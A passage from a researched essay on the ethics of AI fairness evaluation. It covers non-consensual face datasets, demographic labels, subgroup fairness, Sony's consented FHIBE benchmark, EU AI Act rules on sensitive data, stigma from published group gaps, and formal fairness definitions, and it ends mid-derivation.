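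IBM was following common practice in the field. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Genevieve Fried surveyed more than 130 face datasets from a 43-year period and found that researchers had largely stopped asking for consent as they sought more data, according to Biometric Update's *Datasets behind face biometrics reveal fields’ ethical backslide*. Xiang and colleagues looked at 27 datasets used for fairness testing. Only four came with any mention of consent, and the creators of seven had withdrawn them, usually without giving a clear reason.

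Governments have much larger collections. In December 2019 NIST published a test of 189 face-recognition algorithms from 99 developers. Many of the algorithms were 10 to 100 times more likely to misidentify a Black or East Asian face than a White one, according to Scientific American's *How NIST Tested Facial Recognition Algorithms for Racial Bias*. NIST used about 18 million photographs of more than eight million people: FBI mugshots, visa and immigration application photographs, and pictures of travellers entering the United States. The NIST manager Craig Watson told the magazine that the photographs had gone through human-subject, legal and privacy reviews before NIST received them. NIST keeps the photographs on its own machines and runs the companies' software there, so the companies never get them.

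Os Keyes, Nikki Stevens and Jacqueline Wernimont criticised this practice in Slate in 2019. Biometric Update's *Researchers say NIST biometric datasets include images of vulnerable individuals* summarises their article, which drew on public documents and freedom-of-information requests. They reported that NIST's tests used, without consent, pictures of visa applicants, people under arrest, dead people and sexually exploited children. They wanted more regulation, written by ethicists and by advocates for immigrants and children, instead of more diverse datasets. NIST replied that other agencies had collected the pictures for their own purposes. It added that the pictures of children had never left the Department of Homeland Security, which was considering the software for investigations of child exploitation.

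The Multiple Encounter Dataset contains pictures of dead people whom the authorities had photographed more than once. The FBI supplied the pictures in December 2008, according to Watson's *Multiple Encounter Dataset I (MEDS-I)*. Unlike the 18 million photographs, these can be downloaded, from the page for NIST's *Special Database 32*. Keyes, Stevens and Wernimont found that 47.5 per cent of the pictures showed Black people, who made up 12.6 per cent of the US population. Relative to population, pictures of Black people were therefore about six times as common as pictures of everyone else. The skew came from whom the police had arrested, not from any evaluator's attempt to balance the groups, and some of the pictures were taken before any trial. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), a report on demographic differences that covers unfairness to Black people and others, uses six pairs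 of these dead arrestees' mugshots as illustrations.

Another downloadable set, Special Database 18, held 3,248 mugshots of 1,573 people, 175 of them minors. NIST maintained it for decades, until a journalist asked about it in 2023, according to Beautiful Public Data's *Special Database 18* (2023). One study that cited the set tried to infer "criminal tendency" from faces. The publisher later retracted the study because the researchers hadn't sought ethics approval, according to The Markup's *Special Database 18* (2023).

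Sealing the collection prevents most of the exposure but doesn't solve the lack of permission. A visa applicant has to hand over a photograph and cannot realistically refuse. Rights groups have objected on similar grounds to research use of migrant children's faces, arguing that consent is impossible under that kind of pressure (Biometric Update's *DHS biometrics collected from migrant kids could solve FRT training dataset shortfalls*). Still, false matches are so rare that measuring them for several groups takes a great many faces, the risk to each person was tiny, and the results mattered to anyone the police might misidentify. The downloadable mugshots are much harder to defend, because NIST already had a way to test software without handing out pictures, and files can't be recalled once strangers have copied them.

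### The label dilemma

"By definition, fairness evaluation requires demographic information," according to *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026). Evaluators cannot calculate an error rate for Black women, for example, unless someone has labelled which faces belong to Black women. But such labels are often crude, and the people they describe seldom chose them.

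NIST had only the information each agency had recorded. The FBI recorded race as black or white. For the Homeland Security pictures, NIST used country of birth as a stand-in for race and sorted the countries into seven regions, so someone of Indian descent born in London would count as European. *FairLens* (Khazaie, Radwan and Raza, 2026) tested eight models that answer questions about images, using 1,505 faces from UTKFace, a 2017 dataset that labels everyone as male or female and as White, Black, Asian, Indian or "Other". The 83 people under "Other" may have little in common, so a model could treat some of them well and others badly without the average showing it. Khazaie and colleagues list both the gender and race labels as limitations.

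Xiang and colleagues argue that guessing someone's race or gender from a picture can entrench stereotypes, hurt the person if the guess is wrong, and distort the test results. To see the effect on the results, suppose a program is wrong about 20 per cent of women and 10 per cent of men, and the test includes equal numbers of each. If raters mislabel a random tenth of each group, the people labelled "women" are nine-tenths women and one-tenth men, and the program's measured error for them is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 10 = 19 per cent. For those labelled "men" it is 11 per cent, so the measured gap is 8 points when the true gap is 10.

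Raters' labeling mistakes are unlikely to be random, which can make them more damaging. Xiang and colleagues found that CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text, frequently misgendered people whose hair did not fit gender stereotypes, such as men with long hair. A rater guessing from the same haircut would record the model's mistake as the correct answer, and the test would miss the model's failures on these people.

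Even accurate group labels can leave out much of a person's experience. Raji and colleagues discuss intersectionality, a concept from the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw. Crenshaw argued that systems of power combine, so a person in several marginalised groups may have an experience different in kind from that of someone in only one. For instance, an employer's treatment of a Black woman may not be a mixture of how it treats Black men and White women. An audit that crosses skin colour with gender can show that a product makes more errors on Black women, but it shows little about what those errors mean in their lives.

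CelebSET also shows how an unbalanced attribute can make a result harder to interpret. Its lighter-skinned women were 32 years old on average and its darker-skinned women 37, while lighter-skinned men averaged 39 and darker-skinned men 41. Microsoft's 29-point gap in guessing age was between the two groups of women, and some of it could come from their difference in age if the product was more accurate on younger faces.

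Evaluators can find some faults without group labels. *FairLens* includes questions that a photograph can't answer, such as whether the person is a nurse or a doctor, and the right response is "Cannot tell". Llama-3.2-Vision, a model from Meta, gave some other answer 99 per cent of the time. The gap between groups was only 0.7 points, because the model guessed about nearly everyone. An evaluator could have discovered this without knowing anyone's race. Khazaie and colleagues conclude that unwarranted guessing was a bigger problem in the models they tested than unequal treatment. Evaluators who are mainly worried about such guessing can reasonably leave out group labels, but they would then miss a model that guesses "doctor" for White men and "nurse" for everyone else.

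### Fair by race, fair by gender

If evaluators use group labels, checking one label at a time isn't enough. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a system that accepts all Black men and White women and rejects everyone else. If 100 people apply from each combination of race and gender, the system accepts half of the applicants of each race and half of each gender, so separate checks on race and gender would miss that it rejects every Black woman and every White man.

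| | Men accepted | Women accepted | Total by race |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black applicants | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| White applicants | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| Total by gender | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 200 of 400 |

Suppose a system accepts 50 per cent of Black applicants, White applicants, men and women, but rejects every Black woman and every White man. It would pass an audit that checked race and gender separately. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party, though it can happen unintentionally. They found similar if less extreme violations after applying standard methods to real data. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites later research in which common fairness fixes often passed checks on single attributes but failed on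 combinations of them.

Their remedy is to check a large family of subgroups at once. For each subgroup *g*, the auditor calculates

violation(*g*) = α(*g*) × β(*g*),

where α(*g*) is the subgroup's share of the population and β(*g*) is the difference between its acceptance rate and the overall rate. The system passes if no subgroup's violation exceeds a chosen tolerance. In the example, women have α = 0.5 and β = 0, so their violation is zero. Black women have α = 0.25 and β = 0.5, which gives 0.125, so any tolerance below that catches the problem.

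Multiplying by α makes small groups count for less. The statistical reason is that nobody can reliably measure the acceptance rate of a group with three members in the data. But if a system accepts half of all applicants and rejects everyone in a group that makes up 1 per cent of the population, its violation for that group is only 0.005, which passes with a tolerance of 0.01. The formula therefore gives people in very small minorities little protection, and an auditor who is concerned about them has to look at their results separately.

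The number of subgroups also grows quickly, and ten yes-or-no attributes give 1,024 combinations. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding the worst-treated subgroup can be impractically slow, though ordinary machine-learning methods often manage it. They turn the search into a game in which an "Auditor" program looks for the subgroup with the largest fairness violation and a "Learner" program adjusts the system to reduce it, repeating until neither can do better. In a trial on a dataset about communities and crime, this method roughly equalised error rates across groups defined by 18 attributes.

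No system that makes mistakes can treat every conceivable subgroup equally, because the people it got wrong are themselves a subgroup. Somebody therefore has to decide which attributes matter, and that is a moral choice rather than a mathematical one. Each added attribute is also another sensitive fact to record about every person in the test, so catching fairness gerrymandering means giving up some privacy. People in the smallest groups lose the most, because someone who is the only person in a dataset with a particular combination of age group, ancestry, skin tone and pronouns is easy to single out.

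### A dataset built on consent

In AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025), Xiang, who led the work on FHIBE, describes a catch-22 in which developers who wanted to make their models more ethical by measuring bias had to use unethically sourced pictures. FHIBE, which contains 10,318 photographs of paid volunteers, is Sony AI's attempt to show that developers can measure bias without such pictures.

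Outside companies recruited adults online for Sony's image benchmark, FHIBE. The recruits sent in photographs of themselves and described their own pronouns, ancestry, skin tone and hair. The median payment was 12 times the local minimum wage for the time involved. Before signing up, recruits learned that the pictures would be public and that someone might misuse them, for example for deepfakes or fake dating profiles (Hutiri and Hoag (2025), in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*). Sony painted over bystanders and number plates. It also collected information on disability, pregnancy, height and weight, but published it only as totals.

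People pictured in Sony's dataset have the right to withdraw, and Sony promises to handle a request within 30 days. It removes the pictures, replaces them with similar ones where it can, and tells everyone who downloaded the dataset to delete the old version. Raji and colleagues worried that removing pictures changes a benchmark, and replacing them partly solves this problem. Withdrawal can't undo research or software already derived from the pictures, and it depends on downloaders deleting the old version.

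Asking people to describe themselves in detail also produced better explanations of bias. Three programs for checking whether photographs show the same person were less accurate for people who use "she". Xiang and colleagues traced this to greater variety in hairstyles, so a developer could respond by making the software cope better with changes of hairstyle. Another finding was that one program was worse at finding the faces of people who use "he", partly because more of them were bald. Findings like these ease the conflict between privacy and representation, because developers may not need more photographs of a group to make the software more accurate for it.

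The largest gaps were between groups that combined several attributes, and they were larger when the groups used both skin tone and ancestry than when they used only one. This is evidence against the common practice of using skin tone as a proxy for race. The pattern varied between programs. RetinaFace, a face detector, did worst on lighter-skinned men of African ancestry, while another, MTCNN, did best on lighter-skinned women of African ancestry. Results on FHIBE also differed from those on FACET, an older dataset, on whether programs detect darker-skinned or lighter-skinned people better. For one program, the difference by skin tone disappeared in pictures where most of the body was visible, so it probably had more to do with people being partly hidden than with skin colour.

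Consent was expensive and difficult to verify. Sony collected 28,703 pictures at $10.75 each, but discarded 5,855 because of problems with consent or copyright forms, and thousands more for poor quality or suspected fraud. Collection therefore cost about $30 for each picture it kept, or $74 including fixed costs. Neither figure includes the cost of the 25 researchers, engineers and managers who worked on the project. At $30 each, a collection the size of NIST's, which has 18 million pictures, would cost more than $500 million.

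The fraud resulted partly from paying people fairly. Older people were harder to recruit, so the recruiting companies offered more for their pictures, and some participants apparently sent in photographs of strangers. Sony removed 3,848 suspicious images. It then searched by hand for 400 of the remaining people and found 14 of them online, or 3.5 per cent. If the rate is the same among those it didn't search for, roughly 55 people in the published dataset may have photographs elsewhere on the internet. Some may have posted their own pictures, but others may not know that their pictures are in FHIBE.

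FHIBE also has gaps. Participants had to know English, and residents of mainland China and of California, Illinois, Texas and Washington could not take part. Older people and people with lighter skin are under-represented. Subjects tend to stand in the middle of the frame, and programs often scored better on FHIBE than on pictures taken from the web, so the dataset may make programs look more capable than they are. About 45 per cent of the pictures come from Africa and 4 per cent from Europe. This corrects a long-standing bias towards rich countries, but people in poorer countries bear most of the privacy risk as a result. They consented and were paid, which makes collecting their pictures much more defensible than scraping, though a payment of many times the minimum wage is harder for a poor person to turn down.

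FHIBE's most serious limit comes from a rule that protects its subjects. Hutiri and Hoag report that nobody may use it to evaluate tools for law enforcement or emotion recognition, or certain high-risk tools for work, education and immigration. Users also may not predict the subjects' gender or race from it, which seems to rule out repeating the gender test in *Saving Face*. The volunteers have good reason not to want their faces to help improve police software. But the excluded tools are among those whose mistakes do the most damage, and anyone testing them for bias still has to use other images, probably the mugshots and visa photographs.

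### What EU law permits

European data protection law treats some information as especially sensitive, including ethnic origin, health, religion and sexual orientation. An organisation generally needs a person's explicit consent, or one of a few other legal grounds, to use such information. Age and sex are not in this category, so a company can compare its software's errors for men and women more easily than for ethnic groups.

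The EU's AI Act of 2024 made an exception for detecting bias, but only for providers of high-risk systems, meaning the companies that develop and sell products such as hiring software. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, replaced this with a broader one, Article 4a. It has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. It also covers deployers, the organisations that use a system, and it extends to systems that are not high-risk. An employer can now record applicants' ethnic origin to find out whether its screening software rejects some groups unfairly. The legal ground is the public interest in detecting bias, so the employer doesn't need each applicant's explicit consent. It does have to meet six conditions:

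- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical limits restrict reuse of the data, with strong security and measures such as replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, under a duty of confidentiality, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
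- Its records explain why it needed the data and why nothing else would have worked.

The use must also be "strictly necessary". The European Commission had proposed "necessary", but the Council and Parliament raised the standard, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Mondaq reports that European data protection authorities had supported the general aim of making the Act more practical but listed the wider use of sensitive data among their concerns.

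The first condition will become stricter if synthetic faces improve. Khazaie and colleagues chose real faces because image generators can introduce their own flaws and biases, and a company could make the same argument. If synthetic faces become good enough, that argument will no longer hold, and evaluators will have to leave real people out of such tests.

The ban on access by other parties protects people's privacy but limits outside scrutiny. A university researcher who wants to publish a labelled dataset like CelebSET can't rely on Article 4a, because she is neither a provider nor a deployer and because publication would give everyone access. She would need the subjects' explicit consent, as Sony obtained for FHIBE, or some other legal ground. It is less clear whether a company could let a hired auditor examine the data on its premises. The deletion rule also limits scrutiny, because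 the data behind a company's claim to have fixed a bias may no longer exist when an outsider wants to check it.

Article 4a permits bias testing but does not require it of deployers or makers of lower-risk systems. The Act does require providers of high-risk systems to look for bias, but the Omnibus postponed that duty to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. These providers may already use sensitive data to prepare.

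## Whether testing and published group gaps stigmatise

Evaluators who label the people in a test by group can also publish error rates by group. Publishing them may push a company to repair its product, but it may also lower the standing of the groups with the highest error rates. Psychologists have studied versions of this concern for decades in exams, classrooms and news reports, but hardly at all in AI.

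Stigma is a mark of lower standing that a person bears because they belong to a group. They needn't have done anything to earn it, and those who look down on them may know nothing else about them. Representational harm is done to a whole group, and each member then carries the stigma into situations such as a job interview or a visit to a shop.

### Three routes from a test to a stigma

Suppose an employer uses AI software to grade a written test, and applicants from one ethnic group get lower grades on average. Members of that group could suffer in three ways:

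- **The test-taker reacts.** An applicant who knows that people expect her group to do badly worries about proving them right, and the worry spoils her answers.
- **The institution acts on the score.** The employer interviews fewer people from the group, so fewer of them get the experience that would have improved their writing.
- **The public reads the gap as a trait.** Newspaper readers conclude that people from the group can't write, although the fault may lie in the software.

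Evidence that one of these happens is not evidence that the others do, and they need different remedies. For example, keeping the results out of the newspapers wouldn't stop the employer from acting on them.

### What AI benchmarks share with IQ tests

Many of these worries began with IQ tests. *Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2022) argues that AI benchmark designers face the same difficulties as IQ researchers, because both set standard tasks, score performance on them and rank the results.

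The argument starts from the idea of a thick concept, a term that both describes and evaluates. Calling someone open-minded describes how they respond to new evidence and also praises them for it. "Intelligent" works the same way, whether it refers to a child or a chatbot. Whoever decides which abilities count as intelligence therefore also decides which ones deserve praise.

That decision appears first in the choice of tasks. An IQ test may combine up to 15 of them, such as defining words, solving visual puzzles and repeating strings of digits. Some researchers hope to avoid value judgements by defining intelligence statistically, as *g*, a hidden factor that explains why people who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li reply that *g* helps only at the most general level. Researchers still disagree about which narrower abilities exist, and some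 suspect that *g* itself changes with the tasks in the test. Benchmark designers can't test everything either, and what they leave out reflects what they care about. Language datasets, for instance, have concentrated on Indo-European languages.

Values also affect what counts as a valid test. IQ researchers defend their tests by showing that scores predict health, education and success at work, which are outcomes people value. A benchmark designer likewise has to choose which real-world performance a score should predict, and how much evidence is enough. The amount of evidence required should depend on how bad it would be to get the answer wrong, which philosophers call the argument from inductive risk. Designers still may not adjust the scores to suit their politics. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li hold that once designers have openly chosen the tasks and standards, only evidence should decide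 how a system does on them.

Sorting by score can make the scores self-fulfilling, and this is the part of the argument closest to stigma. If a school gives fewer resources to children with low scores, they may do worse on the next test, and the first test will seem to have measured something fixed. Something similar could happen to AI models. Investors fund the kinds of model that do well on current benchmarks, and other kinds fall further behind for lack of money and suitable hardware.

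Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li extend this to categories of people. Programs score well on a benchmark for telling men from women in photographs if they reproduce conventional ideas of how men and women look. If companies then use those programs on the public, people have a reason to dress in ways the programs recognise, and later photographs will fit the convention better. This is possible, but Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li argue for it without measuring it.

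The comparison with IQ testing is convincing about the design of tests but weaker about stigma. A model that comes last on a leaderboard has no social standing to lose. The groups in its test data do, but most fairness gaps measure how a machine treated them, whereas an IQ gap measures how the test-takers themselves performed. When Clarifai's product misjudged the gender of darker-skinned women in the *Saving Face* audit, the mistake was Clarifai's and gave readers no good reason to think less of the women.

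The comparison fits much better when the AI system scores people, as in hiring, exam marking or predicting who will commit a crime. The published table may then include each group's average score, and readers can easily mistake these averages for measures of the groups' abilities.

### How the test-taker reacts

Steele and Aronson (1995), in *Stereotype Threat and the Intellectual Test Performance of African Americans*, named the first of these routes "stereotype threat", the risk of confirming, by one's own behaviour, a negative stereotype about one's group. Someone can feel this threat without believing the stereotype, as long as they know that other people might.

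In the first experiment, 114 Black and White students at Stanford University had half an hour to answer 30 hard verbal questions. Some heard that the test measured their verbal ability. Others heard that it was a study of how people solve problems, or that it was a challenge. Black students who thought the test measured ability did worse than Black students who didn't, and worse than White students with the same instructions. But the evidence that the instructions affected Black students more than White students, which is the most important comparison, was weak (*p* < .19, where psychologists usually require less than .05).

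A second experiment, with 40 women in four groups of ten, showed a clear difference on the same comparison (*p* < .01). Black women who thought the test measured ability finished about 12 questions, against 19 for Black women who didn't. The first group did not report more anxiety, so it remained unclear why they worked more slowly.

People often misread these results as showing that the gap between Black and White students disappears when the threat is removed. In the second experiment, the White women had an average score of 655 on the SAT, a college admissions test, and the Black women had an average of 603. Steele and Aronson adjusted their results to remove that difference. The finding that Black students "matched" White students therefore applies to students with the same SAT scores, and the gap in SAT scores remained. Tomeh and Sackett (2022) report in *Continued Misinterpretation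 of Stereotype Threat* that an earlier review found this mistake in many scholarly articles, textbooks and press reports.

Later researchers have mostly found smaller effects. They usually express them as

*d* = (average score under threat − average score without it) / standard deviation,

where the standard deviation measures how spread out the scores are. Shewach, Sackett and Quint (2019), in *Stereotype Threat Effects in Settings With Features Likely Versus Unlikely*, combined 45 samples, with 3,532 people in all, tested under conditions that could occur in a real exam. The average effect was −0.14, or 14 points on a test with a standard deviation of 100. In a few studies that used real exams or rewarded good performance, it ranged from zero to −0.14. They also found signs that studies with positive results had been more likely to reach print, so the true effect may be smaller still.

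The largest recent replication found almost no effect on women's mathematics scores from telling them beforehand that the test would measure differences between the sexes. Stoevenbelt and colleagues (2026), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated a 2005 experiment that had found an effect of −0.82 in a sample of 45. Across eight new runs of the experiment, the effect among 822 women was −0.006 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.15 to 0.14). A commentary, *On the Limits of Contextual Malleability in Cognitive Performance*, calls this the most rigorous test so far of the effect on women's mathematics.

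It is less certain whether the effect holds for Black Americans, the group in the original experiments. *The effect of stereotypes on black college test scores* (Alston, Darity and colleagues, 2022) found no effect on students at a historically Black university, but the stereotype might have unusually little force there. *Protocol for a meta-analysis of stereotype threat in African Americans* (Warne and Larsen, 2024) reports that only two earlier meta-analyses gave separate results for Black Americans, drawing on 16 and 10 studies. A much larger test, the Psychological Science Accelerator's *PSA005*, is meant to recruit about 2,700 Black students at 27 American sites and compare several ways of raising and lowering the threat.

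Defenders of the theory think the replications test it too narrowly. In *The Report of Stereotype Threat's Demise Has Been Greatly Exaggerated*, Murphy argues that the threat is an experience, and that a lower score is only one possible result. A woman who dreads confirming a stereotype might try harder and do well, especially on an easy test. Murphy also thinks that stereotypes about women and mathematics have weakened since the 1990s, and reports that a forthcoming meta-analysis finds that the effect is fading for women's scores but persisting for Black people's. Warne and Larsen complain that supporters tend to produce such explanations after a study has failed, and think a robust effect shouldn't need so many special conditions.

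Murphy's distinction is still useful, because a test that people experience as humiliating harms them even if their scores don't change. *Stereotype Threat at Work* (von Hippel, Kühner and colleagues, 2024) combined 61 samples totalling 40,134 people and found that employees who felt more stereotype threat were more exhausted, less satisfied and more likely to want to leave. These are correlations, and a bad employer could cause both the sense of threat and the exhaustion.

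The claim that stereotype threat accounts for much of the difference between groups' scores has lost the most support. The meta-analysis *Stereotype Lift and Stereotype Threat Effects on Subgroup Mean Differences* (2024) also examined stereotype lift, in which people do better because the stereotype is about someone else. It found a lift effect of 0.09 and attributes most of the gap between groups to other causes. Attempts to close gaps by reducing the threat have also been disappointing. FORRT's *Reducing the Racial Achievement Gap*, an entry in a database of replications, lists three attempts to replicate one well-known classroom intervention, all of which failed.

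This route matters for AI evaluation only when a person performs for the system, as in an automated interview or exam. It doesn't apply when an evaluation uses stored photographs, because the people in them aren't performing a task.

### When institutions act on a score

The classic experiment on the second route is Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson's *Pygmalion in the Classroom* (1968). They told teachers at a Californian primary school that a test had picked out pupils who were about to make rapid progress, but they had chosen the names at random. A year later the chosen pupils had gained about four IQ points more than the others, mostly because of large differences in the two youngest year groups. Critics questioned whether the IQ test was suitable for children that young.

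In 2005, Lee Jussim and Kent Harber reviewed 35 years of research on teachers' expectations. They concluded that these expectations do affect pupils, but usually only slightly, and that the effects don't build up much over time. Expectations predict results mainly because teachers are often right about their pupils. But Jussim and Harber thought the effects might be stronger for pupils from stigmatised groups.

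These studies don't show what a published *group* gap does. Rosenthal and Jacobson gave teachers false information about particular children. For a published gap to affect a child, a teacher who reads that one ethnic group scores lower on average would have to apply that average to the child, and then treat the child differently enough to matter. Some teachers probably do both, but the total effect can hardly be larger than the effect of telling teachers about the child directly.

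Institutions can also do harm by following a rule, even if nobody's expectations change. Suppose the manager of the wine shop in the earlier example reads that the shop's age-checking software makes more errors on darker-skinned customers, and tells staff to ask all of those customers for a passport. The manager may think this is a sensible response to a fairness report, but the customers are treated worse than before the test, and other people in the queue can see it. An evaluator could make this less likely by publishing a recommendation with the result, such as raising the age threshold for everybody or buying a different product.

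### How readers respond to published disparities

Learning about a disparity may make people less willing to fix it, contrary to what campaigners often assume. In *Racial Disparities in Incarceration* (Hetey and Eberhardt, 2014), White voters at a train station near San Francisco watched a 40-second video of 80 prisoners' mugshots. Some saw a version in which 25 per cent of the prisoners were Black, and others saw one with 45 per cent. They could then sign a real petition to soften California's "three-strikes" law, which could mean life in prison for a third offence as small as shoplifting. Voters who saw more Black prisoners were about half as likely to sign, even though both groups thought the law too harsh.

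In a second experiment, New Yorkers read percentages instead of seeing mugshots, and answered questions about "stop and frisk", a police programme of searching people in the street. Those who read that a higher percentage of the prisoners were Black were more worried about crime and less willing to sign a petition against the programme. *Structurally unjust* (2024) later reported similar online experiments that measured support for three-strikes laws.

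| White participants | Version A | Version B | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 62 California voters | 25% of prisoners Black | 45% Black | 52% signed after A, 27% after B |
| 164 New Yorkers | 40% Black | 60% Black | 33% would sign after A, 12% after B |
| 241 Americans online | 40% Black | 60% Black | No difference in support for harsh laws |
| 245 Americans online | No racial figures | 40% Black | More support for harsh laws after B |

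The Californian result is fragile. Its percentages represent 15 of 29 people and 9 of 33, and one fewer signature in the first group would have made the difference statistically non-significant. In its favour, Hetey and Eberhardt stopped collecting data when the petition campaign reached its target, so they couldn't have chosen to stop when the results looked good. The New York result is much stronger statistically (*p* = .001), but participants only imagined signing the petition.

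The last experiment in the table is the most relevant to whether to publish, because it compared seeing a disparity with not seeing one, while the others compared a larger disparity with a smaller one. Its result was only just significant (*p* = .04), after the researchers excluded 42 people who misremembered whether they had seen racial figures. *Structurally unjust* also lists earlier studies, some in which information about disparities made people more punitive and some in which it made no difference.

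Research on COVID-19 supports the same conclusion. According to Mother Jones, the psychologist Allison Skinner-Dorkenoo and colleagues surveyed nearly 500 White Americans in autumn 2020. WDET reports that those who knew more about racial disparities in the pandemic feared the virus less and were less supportive of precautions such as masks. In a follow-up experiment, reading about the disparities had the same effect. A preregistered experiment with a nationally representative sample of 591 White Americans found such a reaction particularly among racially prejudiced people (Stephens-Dougan, 2022).

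There is little good evidence that it helps to explain where a disparity comes from. When Skinner-Dorkenoo's team gave some readers extra information about the systemic inequalities behind the figures, those readers were even less concerned. "It actually made it worse," Skinner-Dorkenoo said, according to Medical Xpress (2022). In the last of the prison experiments, readers who already saw racism as a matter of laws and institutions were less punitive after seeing the figures, but only if they also disliked social hierarchy. *Structurally unjust* measured those beliefs and did not try to change them, so the finding doesn't show that an explanatory paragraph would help other readers.

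These experiments measured support for policies and fear of a disease, but none measured stigma directly. Someone who reads that Black people are at greater risk may stop wearing a mask because the danger now seems to be somebody else's, without thinking any less of Black people. Such indifference can lead to deaths, but it differs from contempt. The prison experiments come closer to measuring stigma, since Hetey and Eberhardt found that fear of crime partly explained the New Yorkers' answers, and this fear plausibly draws on a stereotype of Black people as criminals.

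### Deficit framing and the case for reporting gaps

Maggie Walter, a palawa (Tasmanian Aboriginal) sociologist, objects to how governments count Indigenous peoples. Walter calls the usual official statistics "5D data" because they concern disparity, deprivation, disadvantage, dysfunction and difference. The figures may all be accurate, but governments choose what to measure, treat the rest of the population as normal, and record how far Indigenous people fall short. This practice, called deficit framing, may lead readers who see only such figures to think of the people themselves as the problem. Nobody collects data on much of what communities would like to know, such as whether a language is recovering or whether a hospital treats its patients with respect.

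In *Indigenous Statistics* (2013), Walter and the Métis scholar Chris Andersen argue that Indigenous people should design and carry out quantitative research themselves.

Fairness audits are open to the same criticism. "Darker-skinned women score 29 points lower on age estimation" makes lighter-skinned women the standard and attributes the failure to the people in the photographs. Auditors could instead write "Microsoft's product misjudges the ages of darker-skinned women more often", which reports the same gap as a failure of the product. This wording is more accurate and no harder to write, so auditors should use it whether or not it reduces stigma. It doesn't answer Walter's other complaint, about who chooses what to measure.

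The counterargument is that gaps go unrepaired unless someone reports them. Australia's constitution excluded Aboriginal people from official population counts until 1967, and being left out of the statistics did not protect them from contempt or neglect. In AI, Microsoft and Amazon nearly closed their gender gaps after auditors publicly criticised them. Despite the experiments, Skinner-Dorkenoo thinks people need to recognise disparities to act on them, WDET reports. The researchers ask journalists to report disparities more carefully, according to the British Psychological Society.

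An auditor could try to get a product fixed without publicity by sending group results only to the company and its regulator. That might work where the regulator can force a change. Elsewhere, it would remove the public pressure that seems to have made Microsoft and Amazon act, and the people affected would not learn that the product works badly for them. They have the strongest claim to the information, and there is no practical way to tell them without telling everyone else.

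### What nobody has measured

No well-known study has measured whether a published AI fairness result stigmatises anyone. The experiments above concern exams, prisons and a virus. A table of software errors may have a different effect, because readers can blame a company for a bad product more easily than they can blame anyone in particular for a prison population. The risk of stigma is probably greatest for systems that grade people, and for topics such as crime where a damaging stereotype already exists.

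The question would be fairly easy to study. Researchers could randomly show readers one of three reports on the same hiring software: one with only its overall accuracy, one with a gap between groups described as the software's failure, and one with the same gap described as one group's lower scores. They could ask how competent readers think members of that group are, whether they would hire one, and whether the company should fix the software. They would need about 400 readers per version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two versions. *Structurally unjust* paid its online participants $1 each, so 1,200 readers would cost $1,200 at that rate.

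## Turning fairness into a score

Any published gap between groups depends on how the evaluator chose to measure fairness. Two evaluators can test the same hiring software on the same applicants and disagree about whether it is fair, because one compares how many people from each group get an interview and the other compares how often the software is wrong about them. The choice can also cause harm, since developers may change their products to improve whatever score evaluators publish.

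### Four steps of measurement

Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement of (Un)fairness for Generative AI*, divide measurement into four steps, which they take from earlier work that draws on the social sciences. A company that wants to know whether its CV-screening software is fair to women might go through them like this:

1. It starts with a vague concept, such as "the software should treat women fairly".
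2. It turns the concept into a definition, for example that equally qualified women and men should have the same chance of an interview.
3. It builds an instrument, perhaps 2,000 old applications that managers have marked as qualified or unqualified, plus a formula for comparing the results.
4. It runs the software on the applications and gets a score, such as a gap of four percentage points.

A mistake at one step carries into later steps. If the managers undervalued women's experience, they marked some qualified women as unqualified, and software that rejects those women will look accurate. Truong and colleagues think that people who evaluate generative AI (systems that produce text or images) often skip the second step. They use a ready-made dataset and formula without writing down what would count as unfair.

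### Three definitions of a fair decision

Researchers have proposed many definitions of fairness for software that selects some people and rejects others. Most disputes involve the three below. In the formulas, P means the share of people and the vertical bar means "among".

Demographic parity requires the software to select the same share of each group:

P(selected | group 1) = P(selected | group 2)

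Equal error rates require it to make each kind of mistake equally often in both groups. It can select an unqualified person or reject a qualified one, so there are two equations:

P(selected | unqualified, group 1) = P(selected | unqualified, group 2)

P(rejected | qualified, group 1) = P(rejected | qualified, group 2)

Equal predictive value requires a selection to be equally reliable in both groups:

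P(qualified | selected, group 1) = P(qualified | selected, group 2)

All three sound reasonable, but software can rarely satisfy them together. Suppose there are two groups of 100 applicants, with 50 qualified people in the first and 20 in the second. The software selects 80 per cent of the qualified people in each group, and 80 per cent of the people it selects are qualified.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
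| --- | --- | --- |
| Selected | 50 of 100 (50%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Qualified people rejected | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Unqualified people selected | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |
| Selected people who are qualified | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |

The software has equal predictive value for both groups and rejects qualified people in each group equally often. But an unqualified person in group 1 is four times as likely to get an interview as an unqualified person in group 2, and the software is far from demographic parity.

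This isn't a programming error. Let *p* be the share of a group that is qualified, *r* the share of those people whom the software selects, and *v* the predictive value. For every correct selection there are (1 − *v*)/*v* wrong ones, so

share of unqualified people selected = *r* × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *p*/(1 − *p*).

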